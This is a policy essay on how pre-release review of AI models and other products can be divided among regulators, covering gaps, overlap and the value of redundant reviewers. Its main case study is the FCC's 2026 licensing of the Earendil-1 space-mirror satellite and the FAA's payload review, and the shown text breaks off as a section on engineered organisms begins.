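# Dividing pre-release review of AI models among several regulators: gaps and duplication

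## How review of one product can be divided, and what can go wrong

Pre-release review is a public body's examination of a product before the maker sells it or otherwise makes it available. Some reviewing bodies can forbid the release, while others can only report their findings. Medicines and pesticides have long gone through such reviews, and several governments now apply some version of them to AI models. Often more than one body has a say, so the law must settle which of them examines what. This is usual in the United States. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on cooperation between agencies, cites a count by Farhang and Yaver in which the average law gives power to almost three executive agencies.

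Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads patients' notes, drafts discharge letters and suggests doses. The company selling the assistant pays a developer for access to a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, and the developer sells the same model to banks, schools and software firms. Regulators must decide who checks for which risks. The model may be able to help somebody make a pathogen or break into a power company's computers, risks that are unrelated to its use in the hospital. The assistant may suggest a dose that kills a patient. An attacker may also use the assistant to reach the hospital's records.

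A safety reviewer, a body that examines the model itself for dangerous capabilities, has the right staff for the pathogen question. The question about doses belongs to a sector regulator, a body that regulates one field, such as medicine, including the AI used in it. Security is harder to assign because the safety reviewer, the medical regulator, a cybersecurity agency and a data-protection authority could each reasonably claim it, or reasonably assume that another was handling it.

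Lawmakers often divide authority among agencies without thinking the division through. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the main legal study of the subject in the United States, suggest that many such divisions are partly accidents. Successive Congresses add new powers to old ones, and the result may be an arrangement that no legislator would vote for as a whole. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, traces the divisions to the committees of Congress, whose own fragmented jurisdictions reappear in the agencies they create. Either way, the divisions last because committees, agencies and the agencies' clients all defend what they have. In a reply to Freeman and Rossi, Biber (2012) describes whether to combine decisions in one agency or split them among several as a permanent question.

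### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest division is by type of product, with each reviewer responsible for whole products of one kind. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets safety standards for nearly all food, while the Department of Agriculture sets them for meat, poultry and processed egg products. Under this division, the medical regulator would review the whole hospital assistant, including the model, and the banking regulator would review a bank's chatbot running on the same model. Every product would have a reviewer, but problems arise with whatever the products have in common. American financial regulation worked this way, with five federal agencies for different kinds of institution. Freeman and Rossi report that critics faulted it for both duplication and inadequacy: some firms answered to several regulators, some nonbank institutions answered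 to none, and nobody dealt with the risks of the new financial conglomerates. In 2010 Congress added a council to watch for risks to the system as a whole. A frontier model used in hundreds of products across a dozen sectors presents a similar problem, since a fault in the model is a fault in all of them.

Regulators can also divide review by part or function, so that one body examines some component or use of a product and leaves the rest to others. The medical regulator might examine a product's dose suggestions but not its letter drafting. *Consumer Product Safety Oversight* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the example of a hand-held infant carrier. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees the carrier when a parent uses it as a car seat, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees it in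 all other uses. Division by use is even less stable for software, because a doctor can turn a letter-drafting tool into a diagnostic one by typing a different question.

When review is divided by kind of risk, several bodies look at the whole product, each for its own hazard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the maximum pesticide residue on food that the FDA otherwise oversees, and the Department of Homeland Security assesses how vulnerable the food supply is. For the assistant, this would mean one body for medical accuracy, one for security and perhaps one for privacy. Each body can work in its specialty, but no one reviews a hazard that falls outside every body's remit, and new technologies tend to bring such hazards.

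Finally, lawmakers can divide review by stage, with one body reviewing something early in the chain and another building on the result. In the licensing of nuclear waste repositories, the EPA sets the limits on radioactive releases, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not grant a licence inconsistent with them. For AI, the stages would be the model, then the product. Dividing review this way is attractive for a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and goes into many products, because a single examination serves them all. But the model's reviewer does its work before anyone has thought of using the model in a hospital, and the hospital product's reviewer has to rely on tests it did not choose. Each reviewer can easily come to believe that the most important checks happen at the other stage.

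Actual systems mix these ways of dividing review. Fifteen federal agencies have some part in American food safety, and they divide the work by both product and risk. The GAO concluded in 2008 that this division had led to inconsistent oversight and wasted resources.

### Five questions for every case

Two countries can divide review among regulators in the same way and get quite different results, because much depends on smaller rules about what happens where the regulators' responsibilities meet. Five questions about those rules help compare the eight cases that follow.

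1. What unit is excluded? An exclusion clause is a rule by which a reviewer leaves out a product, or part of one, because another body regulates it or the law puts it out of reach. The clause may remove a whole product, one aspect of it or one function. If a safety reviewer has to leave out "medical products", the hospital assistant disappears from its view along with the model's knowledge of pathogens. If it has to leave out only "medical performance", the pathogens stay in.

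2. Who checks that all the approvals are in hand? Sometimes there is a lead reviewer, the one body or office that takes the application and the decision and consults the others. Elsewhere the applicant goes from door to door. A power line across federal land may need the approval of numerous regulators and land managers, any of whom can stop it. That protects against a missing approval only if somebody keeps the list.

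3. Who holds residual authority, the power to examine whatever no other reviewer covers? Freeman and Rossi describe federal water management, where two agencies control dams and other works, another protects fish and wildlife, and the EPA looks after water quality. The statutes require the water system to do many things, and none of the agencies is responsible for accomplishing all of them.

4. What happens when a reviewer misses its deadline? Silence can count as consent or as refusal, or the application can simply wait. Under American pesticide law the EPA must ask the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services for their opinions on its draft regulations. If they write back within thirty days, the EPA has to publish their comments with its own response. A letter on the fortieth day does not trigger that duty.

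5. Who reviews later changes? The developer may replace the model six months after the hospital bought the assistant. The hospital may start using it in intensive care. Under a division by stage, the model's reviewer could regard the new ward as a product matter while the product's reviewer regards the new model as a model matter.

### Gap, overlap and duplication

People who complain about divided review usually mean either that nobody reviewed something or that everybody did. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for auditors and policymakers, defines the agency's standard terms for the second problem. Fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need and that there is room to improve the service. Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that two or more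 of them do the same thing for the same beneficiaries. GAO treats the three as a continuum, with fragmentation and overlap as possible early signs of duplication, and says that none of the terms implies that the effects are good or bad.

The GAO defined these terms for government programmes of every kind, including food aid and housing subsidies, so they need narrower definitions for product review. Overlap means that two or more reviewers have power over the same product or risk, and duplication means that they carry out the same examination. The infant carrier is a case of overlap without duplication, because two agencies have power over it but one treats it as a car seat and the other as something parents carry around the house. Agencies told the GAO that this sort of arrangement can make oversight more complete.

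None of the GAO's three terms covers gaps, which are more dangerous than having too many reviewers. A gap is a risk that no reviewer has both the power and the duty to examine before release. An agency that has the power but not the duty will examine the risk only when it has staff to spare. The GAO's review of consumer products found eight agencies with direct responsibilities and at least twelve more in supporting roles, yet it also found recreational boating equipment that might fall under either the Coast Guard or the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Coast Guard officials said that they worked with the commission informally and infrequently, and the GAO warned that some hazards might go unregulated. The number of agencies in a field is therefore a poor guide to whether it has gaps.

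Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" for these arrangements because it suggests literal duplication. They distinguish four kinds. In the first, agencies share one function, as when two bodies enforce antitrust law. In the second, agencies perform the same function for different products, as with food. In the third, agencies have separate missions that conflict, as with border police and the managers of federal land. In the fourth, an applicant needs approval from every agency involved. Only the first kind comes close to plain waste, and they doubt that even it is wasteful, because the two antitrust agencies differ. The Department of Justice can bring criminal cases, while the Federal Trade Commission, which is independent of the White House, tends to seek orders about future conduct.

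### What a second reviewer is worth

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic defence of overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), where he disagreed with reformers who saw every duplicate office as waste. He pointed out that engineers deliberately put spare parts into aircraft, and that a system with enough independent spares can be more reliable than any of its parts. He thought the same could hold for government.

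Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous products, err independently, and can each block a release. A dangerous product gets out only if both miss it, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If each also wrongly refuses 10% of safe products, both accept a safe product 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so together they refuse 19%. In general, if *n* such reviewers each miss a share *m* of dangerous products and wrongly refuse a share *r* of safe ones, together they approve *m*ⁿ of the dangerous products and refuse 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ of the safe ones.

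| Reviewers, each able to block | Dangerous products released | Safe products refused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 19% |
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two, with half of each one's errors in common | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Three, with half of each one's errors in common | 5.0% | 19.2% |

If 50 products in 1,000 are dangerous, a single reviewer releases 5 of them and refuses 95 safe ones. Adding a second independent reviewer, when either can veto a release, stops 4.5 more dangerous products on average and refuses about 85 more safe ones, or 19 safe products refused for each dangerous one stopped. That may be worthwhile if the danger is a pathogen, but it is a terrible trade if the danger is a clumsy discharge letter. If approval from either reviewer is enough instead, 19% of dangerous products are released and only 1% of safe ones are refused.

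The last two rows of the table are the most worrying. Suppose that 5 in every 100 dangerous products have a flaw that the reviewers' common test cannot detect. Both reviewers then miss those 5. Each still misses 10 in all, so each also misses 5 of the remaining 95. These other misses are independent, so both reviewers miss the same one only about 0.3% of the time. Together they release about 5.3% of dangerous products. A third reviewer with the same test lowers this to 5.0%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 5%. Two reviewers of the hospital assistant could easily be in this position, for instance if both relied on the developer's own test results or used the same set of questions. Adding a reviewer who tests in a different way improves the odds of catching such flaws. This also complicates the case for cooperation, because a lead reviewer who sends everyone the same test report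 saves a great deal of work but removes much of the independence that Landau's argument depends on.

All of this assumes that the reviewers examine the same risk, which they don't when review is divided by kind of risk. Three specialists with vetoes, each wrongly refusing 10% of safe products, would together refuse 27.1% of them if their errors were independent. If each specialist also missed 10% of the flaws in its own area, any particular flaw would still have a 10% chance of getting through, because only one reviewer would check for it.

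It also assumes that reviewers work as hard when they share a task as when they work alone. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, dropped that assumption. In his game-theoretic model, a political superior chooses how many agencies should handle a task, and each agency chooses its own policy or effort. Extra agencies can help when their aims differ from the superior's. They help less when even one agency is already close to the superior's view, because each can then leave the work to another, and several agencies may do worse than one. Using the earlier figures, if each of two reviewers relaxes until it misses 32% of dangerous products, the pair together misses about 10%, the same as one diligent reviewer. If each misses 40%, the pair misses 16%.

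The legal scholar William Buzbee extended this idea in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). He argued that when many bodies could act on a problem but none clearly has to, each has reason to hold back. The body that acts first bears the burden and takes the blame, while the benefit is spread across other jurisdictions. Overlapping powers can therefore produce a lasting gap, much as many herders with rights to one pasture can ruin it. *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (2021), a chapter in a volume edited by Sheila Foster and Chrystie Swiney, applies the idea to Hawai‘i, where three counties passed their own ordinances in a field of mismatched and overlapping jurisdictions.

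Landau, Ting and Buzbee all begin with several bodies that have power over one problem. Landau concludes that the problem gets checked twice, Ting that the bodies make less effort, and Buzbee that none of them acts. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether each body has a duty to examine, and whether anyone can tell afterwards that it did not. Applicants bear a burden in all three cases. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied public-private partnerships in China and found that contractors' compliance costs rise with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly.

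### Making several reviewers work together

Freeman and Rossi argue that Congress can rarely merge agencies, and that a merger may only move the problem inside the new agency. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001, but disputes over drug trafficking and immigration control continued. After the Gulf oil spill and the collapse of the US housing market, policymakers instead reorganised the agencies concerned to give each a sharper focus. However, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that although conflicting missions harm an agency's performance, keeping them in one agency can still be better than separating them if the underlying tasks need coordination. Testing an AI model and testing the medical product built around it seem to need such coordination.

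Doran proposes compromise reforms for Congress that would encourage redundancy in designing programmes and discourage it in carrying them out. Under the same approach to pre-release review, several bodies would help write the tests and one body would run them. This would save money and might reduce blind spots in the tests, but it would give up the second examination, which is the source of Landau's gain.

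If the agencies stay separate, lawmakers can still decide how much one must consider another's views. Freeman and Rossi rank the American rules on this from weakest to strongest.

| What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing, though it may consult | The EPA, when it registers a pesticide |
| Consult before acting | Any federal agency whose project might jeopardise a protected species |
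| Consult and respond in public | The EPA, when it writes pesticide regulations |
| Follow the advice unless it conflicts with a legal duty | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, when it licenses hydropower |
| Obtain the other agency's consent | The Secretary of the Interior, who needs the EPA's agreement to rules on coal-mining waste |

A consultation rule can be stronger in practice than its formal position on this ladder suggests. The rule on protected species is only a duty to consult, but an agency that ignores the wildlife services risks penalties and defeat in court, so the consultation works almost as a veto. In the case of the hospital assistant, a medical regulator that is allowed but not required to consult the safety reviewer will sometimes forget to, while requiring the reviewer's consent would let it veto every hospital product that contains a frontier model.

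Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that writing such duties into statute can blur executive accountability and insulate agencies from the President. In practice, most joint policymaking in the United States is voluntary, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. The most common instrument is the memorandum of understanding, in which agencies divide tasks or promise each other information. Freeman and Rossi note that courts generally cannot enforce these memoranda and that no single database holds them, so outsiders may have trouble finding out which agency promised to check what.

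In May 2015 the Coast Guard and the Consumer Product Safety Commission signed a procedure for boating equipment that might fall under either agency. If the agency that hears of a possible defect is not, or may not be, responsible for the item, it calls the other. This keeps complaints from being lost between the two agencies, but the procedure begins only when somebody reports a possible defect, and by then people may already be using the product. The GAO had also asked Congress to consider a formal mechanism for all eight consumer-product agencies. As of February 2026 it had found no legislation to create one.

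## Space launches: a licence that leaves out what other agencies regulate

An American company that wants to put a satellite into orbit usually needs permission from at least two federal agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launch and any planned return to Earth, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the satellite's radio. A satellite that takes pictures of the Earth also needs a licence from the Department of Commerce. According to The Space Review's *Getting to yes—or no*, it remains unclear who can regulate anything else a satellite might do.

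In July 2026 the FCC licensed the radio on Earendil-1, a satellite that will use a mirror 18 metres on a side to light up patches of ground at night. More than 1,800 people had written to the FCC about the satellite, most of them to object, but the FCC said it had no authority over the mirror. That leaves the FAA, whose rules exclude whatever the FCC regulates. Whether the FAA can review the mirror therefore depends largely on how much of the satellite that exclusion covers.

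### How the FAA reviews a payload

The FAA examines satellites in a step called payload review (a payload is whatever the rocket carries). According to the FAA's *Payload Reviews*, the agency normally does this while considering the launch licence, but an applicant can ask for the review earlier. The eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, sets out the procedure in *Payload review and determination* (14 CFR 450.43, as of August 2026).

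1. The launch company, or the satellite's owner or operator, describes the payload. The description covers its function, size, weight and composition, any foreign owners, hazardous or radioactive materials, explosive potential, orbits and encryption. It also covers what the operator intends to do with the payload over its lifetime, including disposal.
2. The FAA checks that the applicant, owner or operator has obtained all required licences, authorisations and permits.
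3. The FAA decides whether the payload's "launch or reentry" would jeopardise public health and safety, the safety of property, national security, foreign policy interests or the international obligations of the United States.
4. For that decision it consults the Department of Defense about national security and the Department of State about foreign policy and international obligations. It also consults other agencies, such as NASA, that have authority over one of the subjects in step 3.
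5. If the FAA sees a problem, it tells the applicant in writing, and the applicant can respond or amend the application. If it refuses a favourable determination, it must give reasons, and the applicant can seek further review.

The exclusion clause applies only to step 3. The FAA makes no safety or national-interest finding about "those aspects of payloads" that the FCC or the Commerce Department regulates, or about payloads that the US government owns or operates. For example, it leaves radio interference to the FCC. It still checks the licences for the excluded aspects, so a satellite without its FCC licence cannot get a favourable determination.

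The FAA therefore keeps the list of approvals, but it checks only for licences that are "required". If no law requires a licence for a mirror, an applicant without one passes step 2, and the FAA has no reason at that point to notice that nobody has reviewed the mirror.

The consultation in step 4 falls in the middle of Freeman and Rossi's ladder. The FAA must consult, but the rule gives Defense and State no veto and does not require the FAA to publish their advice. Section 450.43 also sets no deadline for the departments' replies and has no provision for a department that never replies. The rule is clearer about later changes. The applicant must report any change to the information it supplied, and the FAA then decides whether its determination still holds and may review the payload again.

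### From whole payloads to aspects of payloads

The older rule excluded much more. Under section 415.53 in the 2012 edition of the FAA's regulations, the agency did not review payloads "subject to regulation by" the FCC or the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department. The exclusion applied to the whole payload. Since practically every commercial satellite has a radio, and nobody under US jurisdiction may transmit without an FCC licence, a literal reading exempted nearly all of them from payload review, whatever else they did.

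Under the older rule, the FAA's launch safety requirements still applied to all payloads, including exempt ones, so the agency could consider the risk of a satellite exploding during launch. But it did not separately judge whether launching a particular exempt satellite would endanger health, property or the national interest.

Suppose a satellite has a radio, a camera and a mirror. Under the old rule, the radio alone excluded all three from the FAA's finding. Under the current rule, the FCC handles the radio, Commerce handles the camera, and the FAA handles the mirror unless one of the other two regulates it. The hospital assistant involved the same choice between excluding a whole product and excluding one aspect of it. American medical-device law also draws a line within products, by excluding certain software functions.

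Excluding one aspect of a product from review is harder to administer than excluding the whole product. An FAA official applying the old rule needed to know only whether the FCC or NOAA regulated the satellite. An official applying the new one has to know how far the FCC's powers extend over each thing the satellite does, and the FCC may not have decided. The boundary can also move without any amendment to the FAA's rule, because the FAA's share depends on how broadly the FCC interprets its own powers. This design can prevent gaps, since whatever one agency stops regulating falls to the other, but only if the second agency notices and its own test covers the kind of harm in question.

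The default also changed. Under the old rule, the FAA had to issue a favourable determination *unless* it found that the launch would jeopardise one of the protected interests. Under the current rule, it must issue one *if* the launch would not jeopardise any of them. When evidence is thin, as it normally is for a device that nobody has flown before, the old wording favours the applicant and the new wording arguably does not.

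### What the FCC examined in Earendil-1

Reflect Orbital, a California start-up, wants to sell sunlight after dark to customers such as solar farms and building sites. Its test satellite is Earendil-1, and the company has talked of 50,000 more by 2035. According to The Space Review, Earendil-1 weighs 142 kilograms and could light a spot a few kilometres wide for several minutes at a time, potentially as brightly as the full moon. A peer-reviewed paper puts the brightness at four full moons, according to CNN reporting in HeadTopics' *Space mirror satellite Eärendil-1 faces growing backlash over safety and environmental concerns*.

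The chief of the FCC's Space Bureau granted the application on 9 July 2026, under authority delegated by the commissioners. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026), number DA 26-706, shows how thoroughly an agency can examine the aspect it regulates. On one frequency, the satellite may transmit to a station in Iceland no more than 42% of the time. It must stop transmitting when it comes within five degrees of certain science satellites, as seen from particular places on the ground. The company must also stop sending commands on another frequency whenever NASA's Orion spacecraft is above the horizon during a Moon mission. The FCC worked out these conditions with other federal agencies that had their own satellites or radio services to protect.

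The Bureau also examined orbital debris. Since 2004 the FCC has required satellite applicants to say how they will limit debris, reasoning that it can disrupt satellites and so affects the use of radio. The FCC treats the risk of hitting large objects as zero for a satellite that can steer clear of them, and Earendil-1 has thrusters. Even without using its thrusters, the satellite should fall out of orbit within a year of the end of its mission, and the rules allow five years. Only a titanium fuel tank might survive the fall. The company calculated the chance of a human casualty as 1 in 119,400, about a twelfth of the permitted 1 in 10,000.

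DarkSky International, a group that campaigns against light pollution, warned that if the company lost control of the satellite on its way down, the mirror might tumble for up to a year and send random flashes across the ground. The Bureau thought this unlikely and said that random flashes were in any case irrelevant to its review of a debris plan. It did consider what the tumbling mirror might hit. An "aspect" in the FAA's sense can therefore be smaller than a component, since the FCC reviews the mirror as a collision risk but apparently not as a source of light.

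### What the FCC left out

The Communications Act allows the FCC to grant a licence only if the grant serves the public interest. Most objectors argued, in effect, that approving a harmful mirror could not serve the public interest. The FCC's Bureau replied that the agency's power to consider the public interest covers only what Congress told it to regulate, which is radio and whatever is incidental to radio. The Bureau said the FCC does not gain control over everything a spacecraft does just because the spacecraft is operated by radio. It cited *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. It also cited a 2005 decision in which an appeals court held that the FCC could not dictate the internal design of television receivers.

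The Bureau said it had no authority over the mirror, but went through the objections "for the sake of completeness" as though it did. It put the burden of proof on the objectors and considered only the one satellite. The quality of this review varies a good deal from one hazard to the next.

Eye damage got the most attention. Objectors had submitted calculations suggesting that the reflected light could injure the retina of somebody looking through a large telescope. The Bureau held that this danger was too remote from radio licensing and, in any case, extremely unlikely. It relied on the company's statement that injury would require looking straight at the satellite through a telescope with a lens larger than 12 inches. It said it would weigh that small risk against the benefit of letting American companies test new technology. Zhang (2026), in *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed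 by Astronomers*, reports the reply of the American Astronomical Society, the main professional body, that many amateurs, students and teachers use telescopes of that size. The society added that the 12-inch figure has not been peer reviewed and appears to conflict with earlier peer-reviewed calculations.

DarkSky also makes a more serious complaint, about eye safety. *DarkSky and allies ask the FCC to reverse its approval* (DarkSky International, 2026) says that the group gave the FCC a technical report on the danger to people on the ground. The report found that the light could injure an eye in a fraction of a second, faster than a person blinks. The Bureau's paragraph on eye safety cites other submissions but not this one. The Bureau may have had a good answer to the report, but it did little to examine the risk. It is a radio regulator, it considered the question only hypothetically,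 and it adopted the applicant's figure without checking it.

The Bureau gave aviation safety less attention. A group of aviation organisations asked for a comprehensive safety assessment, and the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents over 80,000 pilots, told the FCC that the application did not adequately analyse the risk to aircraft. The Bureau replied that concerns about glare for pilots and drivers were hypothetical to the extent that they assumed tens of thousands of satellites. It did not discuss glare from the single satellite it was reviewing, or refer the question to the FAA, which regulates aviation.

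Objectors had tried to pre-empt the reply that their fears concerned only a future fleet. The American Astronomical Society (2026) argued in a filing of 30 March that one satellite could do significant physical harm to Americans and to research facilities. It then made its case to FCC staff in person on 29 May, according to its letter (American Astronomical Society, 2026).

The Bureau noted that the FCC has no rules to protect optical telescopes. The International Astronomical Union had asked for five conditions, including that the company keep the beam at least 160 kilometres from registered observatories and publish a schedule of where the mirror will point. The Bureau refused them as redundant because the company had already promised to coordinate with astronomers. The licence binds the company to its promises, including one to coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation.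 According to Zhang, the astronomers also wanted a formal coordination agreement with the National Science Foundation, which the FCC had required of SpaceX and other operators. It is slightly odd for an agency with no power over the mirror to issue a licence containing promises about it, and if the company breaks one, its lawyers can quote the agency's own order against enforcement.

The remaining objections concerned wildlife and human health. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they approve. Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* reports that the FCC has exempted satellite launches from such reviews since 1986. Opponents can still petition for one, but the Bureau defined its action as permission to run a radio station on certain frequencies, which would not affect migrating birds.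 The Bureau added that even if it had to consider the mirror, objectors had offered only general studies of artificial light, with no evidence specific to one satellite. According to DarkSky, the FCC never required the company to disclose where it would point the beam, which would help explain the lack of specific evidence.

The Bureau also weighed the public interest unevenly. It counted the testing of the mirror, a "potentially groundbreaking technology", among the licence's benefits, but left the mirror's harms out of the same analysis. The Bureau could reply that it was crediting the radio for supporting the test, and that it did weigh the harms as a fallback argument. Still, an agency that cannot consider the harms of what a satellite does should probably not count the benefits either.

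### Whether the FAA can examine the mirror

The FCC's retreat ought to give the FAA more to review, because the FAA's clause does not exclude the reflected light if the FCC does not regulate it.

| Aspect of Earendil-1 | FCC's order | FAA payload finding, 2012 rule | FAA payload finding, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Examined, with conditions | Excluded | Excluded |
| Collisions and debris in orbit | Examined and approved | Excluded | Excluded |
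| Light on the ground | Outside its authority | Excluded with the whole satellite | Not excluded, but perhaps not part of the "launch" |
| Hazards during the launch | Not examined | Excluded, though launch safety rules applied | Included |

The FAA's finding concerns the payload's "launch or reentry", which can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, the FAA considers only what might go wrong before the rocket releases the satellite, when a mirror is still folded up and cannot dazzle anyone. On a broad reading, a launch jeopardises public safety if it puts something into orbit that will injure people from there.

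The rest of the eCFR text gives the broad reading some support. The applicant must describe the payload's intended operations over its whole lifetime, its foreign owners, and its encryption, which has no bearing on whether a rocket explodes. The Defense Department's opinion would also be of little use if it could consider a spy satellite only as a physical hazard during launch. So the FAA seems to look beyond the launch at least for national security, and the same phrase, "launch or reentry", governs public health and safety. But that phrase is an awkward fit for a satellite that casts several minutes of artificial moonlight over Nevada a year after launch, and after *Loper Bright* a cautious agency lawyer would probably choose the narrow reading.

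Even the broad reading would help some objectors more than others. Eye damage and dazzled pilots are plainly matters of public health and safety. A ruined telescope detector might count as damage to property. Lost observing time, disturbed wildlife and a brighter sky do not fit any item on the FAA's list, unless another country objects strongly enough to make them a matter of foreign policy.

It is not publicly known whether the FAA has reviewed Earendil-1. The FCC's Bureau does not mention a payload determination in its order, and CNN described the FCC licence as perhaps the only government approval the satellite would need before launch. That may understate the FAA's role. The agency usually reviews a payload together with the launch, so it may not have reached this one yet.

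The satellite has not flown. *Reflect Orbital wants to launch thousands of sunlight-beaming mirrors to space* (2026), a news report from November, gives an expected launch date of the second quarter of 2027 for the company's first test satellite. That satellite may not carry the mirror. According to BGR's *Astronomers Object To This New Sunlight-As-A-Service Program*, the company applied to the FCC in October 2026 for a satellite without a mirror, Earendil-0, which would launch first, no earlier than April 2027.

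Reflect Orbital has not named the launch provider for its first satellite. It plans some launches from American sites and has bought two from Skyroot, an Indian company that launches from India. The FAA licenses launches from US territory and launches by American companies abroad, so a Skyroot launch would ordinarily need no FAA licence and might therefore get no payload review.

### The case against the FCC, and the case for it

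Opponents have asked the full Commission to review the order. PEER's *Petition* (2026), dated 6 August, lists as parties DarkSky, the American Bird Conservancy, Environment America, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, and Earthjustice, the law firm representing them. According to DarkSky International, they argue that the Bureau misread the Communications Act and NEPA, departed from earlier FCC decisions about the physical operation of satellites, and ignored evidence. They want the Commission to reverse the approval and carry out a proper environmental review. If it will not, they propose 16 conditions, including an aviation risk analysis reviewed by the FAA, a cap on brightness at ground level, and a mechanism to stow or defocus the mirror quickly. The Commission has no set date for an answer, and no ruling was publicly known by autumn 2026.

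More broadly, the astronomers argue that the order leaves a gap in the law. Randolph (2026), in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*, writes that as a result no one is responsible for light pollution from satellites. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said at a hearing in July that no federal agency has statutory authority to oversee novel space missions. The American Astronomical Society concludes that the FCC must consider the mirror's effects because no other licensing agency can.

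The Society is surely right about what the order means for the future. The Bureau told objectors that they could comment again if the company applies for a fleet, and that it would judge that application on its merits. But the FCC would lack power over light reflected by 50,000 satellites, just as it does for one, so objections about light would get the same answer. A larger fleet would raise harder questions about collisions, and perhaps about radio.

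It is less clear whether the FCC should have stepped in. *Who Owns the Night Sky* (2026), a legal commentary from before the decision, describes a review framework that focuses on radio interference and debris and does not cover visible light on the ground. If a radio licence carried power over everything that the licensed object does, the FCC could regulate how ambulances drive and where fishing boats fish. The Bureau also argued that an agency should make new rules for a whole industry through a public rulemaking, because inventing conditions for one applicant may mean treating similar companies differently and giving others no chance to comment. Reflect Orbital made a related complaint in its *Consolidated Opposition and Reply* (2026), accusing objectors of using NEPA procedures as "an Administrative Roadblock".

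Critics of this restraint can point to the debris rules. Congress never explicitly told the FCC to regulate debris, and the House Science Committee has criticised it for doing so, according to The Space Review. If a statute about radio allows the FCC to regulate debris, it might also allow it to regulate light. However, debris can destroy other satellites and the radios on them, while sunlight on the ground doesn't interfere with radio signals. The Bureau's line is legally defensible, but as a result no agency with relevant expertise has publicly assessed the danger to eyes or aircraft.

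Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the order as part of a wider trend. Agencies that stick to their assigned subjects can decide faster and duplicate less of each other's work, but someone then has to work out which regulator, if any, covers the effects outside the main licence. The firm advises its clients to map the approvals they need. Companies have good reason to look for approvals they might be missing, but not for risks that require no approval.

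The same briefing covers an FAA proposal that shows how quickly one agency's reliance on another can become outdated. In explaining why it need not do an environmental review, the FCC's Bureau noted that the FAA considers the environmental effects of rocket launches. Three weeks later, on 30 July 2026, the FAA proposed to waive requirements of 13 environmental and natural-resource laws, including NEPA, for commercial launch and reentry licences. The FAA says applicants face duplicative reviews that delay launches without advancing its safety and national security duties. It took comments until 31 August. The FAA's environmental reviews were never likely to cover a mirror in orbit, so the waiver would not by itself create the problem with Earendil-1, but it would remove the review the FCC had cited.

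### A voluntary certificate from the Commerce Department

The government has known for at least a decade that part of space regulation is assigned to no agency. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the United States must provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of what its companies do in space. Companies also wanted a clear approval, because uncertainty discourages investors. According to The Space Review, the Biden White House proposed splitting the job between the FAA and the Office of Space Commerce, a small office within the Commerce Department, while the House Science Committee wanted to give that office the whole job. Neither plan became law.

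In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*. Morgan Lewis reports that it directed the Commerce Department to develop a process for authorising individual space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover. The Office of Space Commerce presented its proposal in March 2026. A company could apply for a "Space Commerce Certification", and the office would circulate the application to other agencies, which would have 30 days to object. The office would have to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. If it did not, the application would succeed automatically.

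That rule on silence gives companies the certainty they asked for. But an overworked office is most likely to put off strange or difficult applications, and these could then win approval because nobody got to them in time. For missions like Earendil-1, it seems that silence should mean refusal instead.

The certificate is voluntary because the office has no statutory power to require it. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told the House Science Committee in July that companies would apply because a single application could satisfy some FAA and FCC requirements, such as the FAA's payload review or the FCC's debris rules. That would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but a company with a controversial mission has less reason to apply. Reflect Orbital, for example, already has its FCC licence, and applying for a certificate would invite objections from astronomers.

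Jordan did say that the office intends to consider scientific effects, including light pollution and harm to astronomy, Zhang reports. He cited the FCC's decision on Earendil-1 as a case where certification would help, since the FCC had not answered the question about activities in space. According to HeadTopics, he also named the space mirror when someone at a hearing asked what kept him up at night.

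If Congress made certification compulsory, the division of work would change without any amendment to the FAA's existing rule. The certificate would become a "required" authorisation, so the FAA would check for it in step 2 and withhold a favourable determination without it. The Commerce Department would also now regulate the activity in orbit, so the FAA would have to drop that activity from its safety finding in step 3. If the certificate is voluntary, the FAA cannot insist on it, and need not drop the activity from its finding, because the activity is arguably not yet "subject to regulation" by Commerce.

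When Jordan testified, the proposal was awaiting a White House decision. If it goes ahead, the office plans to begin with tabletop exercises and a pilot programme for mature technologies, so a first-of-its-kind mirror would have to wait until later.

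## Engineered plants and animals: three agencies working under older laws

Most of the maize, soybeans and cotton in American fields comes from genetically engineered seed. Congress has never passed a general law on reviewing the safety of engineered organisms. Instead, three agencies review them under laws on plant pests, pesticides, food and drugs that Congress wrote for other products. How much review an engineered plant or animal gets depends on which of those older categories it fits.

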